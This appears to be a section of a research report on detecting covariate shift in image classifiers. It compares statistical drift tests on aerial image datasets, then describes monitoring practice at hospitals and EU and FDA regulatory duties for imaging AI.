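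For the shift from RESISC45 to UCMerced with ResNet-18, the researchers tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The results depended on the test as well as the window size. The Cramér-von Mises test did well even with 16 images. It adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves, whereas the KS test uses only the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, did poorly with small windows. The ranking of the tests also varied between networks and image collections. The evaluation counts detections only in shifted windows, so a test could score well even if it raised too many false alarms.

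Single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.77. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one collection misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

Weak evidence from single images can add up to strong evidence from a batch. If scores in the two collections are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.73 means their average scores are about 0.85 standard deviations apart. The average of 16 scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same gap is about 3.4 standard deviations for a window of 16 images and 6.8 for a window of 64.

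The single-image scores were fast on a data-centre graphics card. The largest logit took 0.15 milliseconds per image, maximum softmax probability (MSP) took 0.25, and the Mahalanobis distance, which had the highest AUC, took 3.7. The batch tests generally took longer, and their speed depended as much on the software as on the statistical method. Alibi-Detect ran the KS test faster than NannyML, and its MMD test was faster than the tests that ran on an ordinary processor because it could use the graphics card.

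These times leave out the network's computation and the wait for a window to fill. At one photograph a second, a window of 64 takes over a minute to fill, so even a very fast test could come too late for a drone to avoid an obstacle.

The researchers caution that the places, sensors and image processing may all differ at once between one collection and another. The results therefore do not show which test would detect a new season or a faulty camera, and an operator would need to test those changes separately.

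### Monitoring in working hospitals

Few hospitals monitor incoming images for covariate shift. *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) states that most health systems lack the infrastructure to detect when a deployed tool's performance begins to decline.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 of its own imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Each week, staff check for drift in scan settings and patient demographics, but not in the pixels, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov, chi-squared and other tests. An alert also goes out when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range.

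Some of the most useful warnings came from counting how often each algorithm ran. The weekly count dropped to zero for two of them. One stopped running because the text description attached to a type of brain scan had changed, and the routing software no longer recognised the scans. A two-sample test could not have found this fault, because no images were reaching the algorithm. A change to the hospital's computer systems had disconnected the other algorithm, and staff retired it because a similar one was already in use.

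*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a drift alarm from a live monitor at Clalit Health Services in Israel, but the alarm concerned blood test data, not images. In mid-2023, the monitor detected a change in recorded levels of an enzyme, one of 48 inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. According to the paper, a similar change in a more important input could have affected the model's predictions.

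Hospitals have also tried imaging models prospectively. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes work at six hospitals. One heart-imaging model first ran silently, without showing its results to doctors, and then moved to monitored use with its results displayed. Running a model silently lets a hospital measure its accuracy on the hospital's own patients before anyone relies on it.

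*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system that comes closer to live monitoring of the images themselves. The team installed it at two National Health Service trusts, each of which runs several hospitals, and fed it past chest X-rays to imitate live use. It flagged a small proportion of images as unusual, mostly because of correctable quality problems. The alarm threshold came from roughly the 90th percentile of the scores, which almost guarantees that the system would flag somewhat under a tenth of the images.

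Results on the images and the models' outputs exist for only one trust, because the system deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted it. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the platform. At one trust, the staff who reviewed the models' findings agreed with them increasingly often over three months, a change that no image test could have detected. The staff may have begun to trust the software too readily.

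Almost all the evidence on image-based alarms is retrospective. Koch and colleagues, Kore and colleagues, Merkow and colleagues, Guan and Zhou, and the aerial comparison all used stored images. So did *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), which simulated monitoring at several hospitals, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, which simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. The live warnings at Mayo Clinic and Clalit came from run counts and a blood test rather than images.

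### What regulators require

In the European Union, diagnostic imaging software counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer must monitor it after release. According to Koch and colleagues, the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to maintain a surveillance system throughout the device's life, follow a written plan and report the results. The manufacturer must also take any corrective action it finds necessary and inform the authorities. The researchers propose shift tests as one way to meet these duties, and say that such cautious monitoring goes beyond common practice for older devices.

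The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The device rules for medical imaging remain in force in the meantime.

According to Merkow and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI-enabled devices recommends continuous performance tracking, early detection of data drift and procedures for recalibration. The guidance is not binding, and current practice falls short of it. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as retrospective and reliant on radiologists to label past cases by hand.

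The rules also affect what a manufacturer can do after an alarm. Soin and colleagues warned in 2022 that the FDA's approval process could discourage updates, because changing a model might require a new submission. The agency has since developed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes how it intends to modify a model. If an approved plan covers the change, the manufacturer could retrain a classifier for a new scanner without seeking new approval.
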